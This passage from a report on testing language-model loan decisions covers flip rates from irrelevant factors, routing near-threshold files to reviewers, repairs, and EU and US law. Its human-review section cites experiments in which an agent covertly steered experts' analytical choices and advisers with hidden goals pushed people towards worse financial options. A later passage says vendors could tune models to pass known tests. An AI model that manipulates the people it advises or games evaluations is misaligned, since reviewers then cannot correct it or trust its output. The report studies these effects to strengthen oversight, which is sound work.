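| Near the threshold | 1,600 | 25% | 400 |
| All others | 18,400 | 0.5% | 92 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2.5% | 492 |

Having people review the 1,600 near-threshold files removes 400 of the 492 decisions, or four reviews for each decision removed. Reviewing the other files as well would take 200 reviews for each additional decision removed. At 15 minutes a file, the near-threshold files take 400 hours a month, and the others would take another 4,600.

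The remaining 92 decisions are within the harm-based limit of 100, but the lender may not be able to prove it. Of 500 test files, about 460 would be clear cases, and perhaps two of those would flip. The upper end of the 95% interval for the flip rate would then be 1.6%, or nearly 290 decisions a month. Confirming a rate this close to the limit would take tens of thousands of pairs.

It may be easier to run every live application under both wordings and send a file to a person if the decisions differ. Without noise, this means 492 reviews and 20,000 extra queries. The queries would cost about $360 on Claude Opus 5.5 at the prompt and answer lengths assumed earlier. But this check covers only the wording the lender knows about. Near-threshold files are also the most sensitive to factors that nobody has tested, which is a reason to keep sending them to people.

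The lender also has to recognise near-threshold files, for instance by running each application several times. If its method finds only 80% of them, routing removes 320 decisions instead of 400. Using the model's stated confidence might take less compute, but the lender would have to check whether it identifies unstable decisions, as *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) does for text labelling.

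Routing the 1,600 files to reviewers removes 400 wording-dependent decisions only if the same wording doesn't sway the reviewers. If it changes 10% of their decisions on those files, 160 still depend on the wording, and routing removes only 240. These files may be hard for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tried 64 prompts and found that models' labels generally varied more on texts that human coders had also disagreed on, though the pattern differed by model.

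### Repairs

The lender can try to remove the unwanted effect before limiting the model's authority. Every repair changes the setup, so the lender has to measure the profile again on fresh files.

#### Withholding a field

Withholding a first name stops the model from responding to the name directly, but not from inferring gender or ethnicity from other details. In an experiment discussed in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the researchers suspected that debiasing had corrected surface-level gender bias but not intersectional stereotypes, which concern combinations of gender and race. The new test should therefore include such combinations. *HALF* (2025) does this for hiring by adding six short self-descriptions to each anonymised résumé, one for each combination of two genders and three ethnicities.

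#### Rotating the order

If software lists "approve" first for a random half of applicants, the order can't systematically favour any group, but it still determines the result for some individuals. In the first invented profile, 9% of decisions depended on the order, so randomising it would leave those decisions to chance. It would also lower the approval rate by about 3 points compared with always listing "approve" first. Running both orders and sending cases with different results to a person avoids deciding them by chance.

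#### Averaging over wordings

The lender can ask the model the same question in five different wordings and take the majority answer. This helps least for the closest cases. If the model would approve an applicant under 80% of equivalent wordings, using one random wording gives a 20% chance of refusal, and taking the majority of five reduces that to 6%. If it would approve them under only 60%, the majority reduces the chance of refusal from 40% to 32%.

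The wordings also have to differ in ways that affect the results. In a test of labelling text about investors, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that substituting synonyms shifted the results by 3 points, which was not significant, while restructuring the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. Averaging over five sets of synonyms would therefore have missed most of the effect of wording.

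#### Clearer instructions and fixed rules

Vague instructions leave more room for irrelevant influences. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence under two framings, one that fitted prior beliefs and one that contradicted them. Their conclusions differed by 88 percentage points. Specifying which effect to estimate cut the gap to 72 points, and explaining which measurements came after the exposure cut it to 54. Better instructions helped, but a 54-point gap would still rule out delegation.

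The lender can go further by having the model extract the facts and a fixed rule make the decision from them. The ICE-Guard results showed that this lowers flip rates for most models but can raise them for others.

An engineer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the profile passes may have found a version that passed by chance. If an unacceptable prompt has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such prompts will pass, assuming the tests are independent. The final version therefore needs a test on files that nobody used to choose it.

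### Can human review replace a profile?

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives good reason to think a profile can be necessary even when a person approves every decision. For the trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what causes what. With the help of an AI agent, the participants evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it.

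The task described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) included four analytical decisions with two defensible options each. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know it had been chosen at random.

On the analytical decisions, they chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

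The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who checks only the conclusion may therefore miss the decisions that led to it.

The trial has limits, several of which KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, used one task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not the subject. But ordinary agents also have leanings. Without an assigned side, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Another limit is that the participants worked alongside the agent, whereas a loan reviewer usually sees a finished recommendation.

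Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent didn't make a mistake. The same is true of many near-threshold loans, so a reviewer has no obvious error to catch. If the model's recommendation swayed loan reviewers as strongly as the lean swayed the analysts, routing would remove the dependence on wording from only 112 of the 400 wording-dependent decisions, leaving 288 (72%).

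Studies of other tasks support this conclusion. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated models that had racial preferences and followed their recommendations up to 90% of the time. People may not notice bad advice even when one option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which advisers with a hidden goal shifted participants' preferences towards worse options by up to 38 points in financial scenarios. Most participants still called the advisers helpful.

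Expertise offers some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals completed a data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work closely, but they finished less of it.

The lender can improve its reviews by having staff record a decision before they see the model's. It can test whether this works by showing some reviewers a recommendation to approve a test file and others a recommendation to refuse it. This amounts to measuring the reviewers' sensitivity profile, so human review doesn't remove the need for measurement.

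### Objections to a strict precondition

#### Small users can't afford it

A small lender with no statistician and only a few hundred past files can still afford a basic profile. Running each of 300 files twice unchanged and once with each of six changes, made separately, takes 2,400 queries and costs about $22 on Claude Opus 5.5 in batch mode. If 3% of pairs flip by chance, the test can reliably detect an average effect of about 2.8 percentage points. Writing the changes and deciding whether each should affect the decision will take more time than money, but a trade association could help by sharing a list of factors.

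The objection is still strong for low-stakes uses, where the possible harm may be too small to justify even a few days of work, so the precondition shouldn't cover them.

#### Human decisions may be worse in the meantime

Suppose staff decide 6% of the 20,000 monthly applications wrongly and the model would decide 4% wrongly. Each month of delay then causes 400 extra errors. The Anthropic trial offers some support for the concern that delay leads to more errors. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers didn't assign people to the two conditions at random, so the agent may not explain the whole difference.

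This is a good argument for setting a deadline instead of searching indefinitely for every possible factor. If the basic profile takes two weeks, the delay in this example causes about 200 extra errors. The lender can reduce that number by delegating each type of file as soon as it passes.

#### A profile gives false assurance

Managers may treat a pass as proof that the model is fair and stop looking for problems, even though a profile covers only the listed factors and one setup. The lender can reduce this risk by printing the detection floors, the untested groups and an expiry date on the same page as the result. A profile that doesn't limit what the model may do is probably worse than no profile, because it gives managers a false sense of control.

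#### Developers will tune models to pass

A vendor that knows the test can train its model to ignore the tested names and option orders without making it more stable in general. The lender should therefore keep its test files private, replace some of the factors each time and rerun copies of live applications. It can use a vendor's own profile to help choose what to test, but shouldn't count that profile as a pass.

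#### A profile helps manipulators

A table of phrases that raise the chance of approval would help dishonest brokers, but people can find such weaknesses without it. In simulations reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and Li, 2025), candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model as the evaluator were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Anyone who guesses which model an employer uses can try this. The lender should withhold exact phrases from the public, give supervisors the full results, and fix the cases that are easy to exploit or route them elsewhere. The drawback of secrecy is that applicants also have an interest in knowing what influenced the decisions about them.

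### Staged rollout and monitoring alone

The lender could give the model 5% of applications without measuring a profile first, then increase the share if nothing goes wrong. In the example, about 25 of the first 1,000 decisions would depend on the wording without anyone noticing.

The lender could assign the wording at random and compare approval rates. If the change always pushed decisions toward denial, it would lower the approval rate by about 2.5 points. With about half of applicants approved, reliably detecting that difference would take about 13,000 applicants. Matched pairs would need only a little over 300 files, because each file is tested with both wordings.

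Monitoring can include matched reruns of live applications, which measure the profile after launch. But applicants are harmed until the lender acts on the results. If it waits for two bad months in a row, 984 decisions will have depended on the wording. For loans, this delay is hard to justify when testing beforehand costs so little.

A staged rollout is still useful after a model's profile is judged acceptable. It is better at revealing unexpected problems, such as software faults, factors the profile didn't test and changes in how applicants behave, and it limits how many people they affect. A profile measured beforehand is better for checking known influences.

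### What current law requires

In bank supervision, SR 26-2 leaves out language models. The closest legal counterpart outside bank supervision is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software among high-risk uses. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Providers must also make the systems appropriately robust and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. A lender that builds a credit system on a general model and puts it into service under its own name would normally count as the provider.

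Like a sensitivity profile, these duties require someone to set a threshold and test against it before launch. But the Act doesn't prescribe flip rates, matched pairs or a list of irrelevant factors. A provider could probably use a profile as part of its evidence, or comply with a different kind of test. The Act separately requires human oversight, and overseers are supposed to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Anthropic trial suggests that awareness alone may not be enough, since few participants mentioned the agent's influence.

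The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay covers credit assessment and employment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules will apply to such stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

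Technical standards could make the robustness duty more specific, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The argument over cost continues in Europe too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment eases requirements for some categories of business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

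In the United States, discrimination law can apply even where no rule requires testing in advance. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A profile could help a company find and fix such an effect before launch. It could also become evidence against a company that measured the effect and launched anyway, which may discourage some companies from measuring it.
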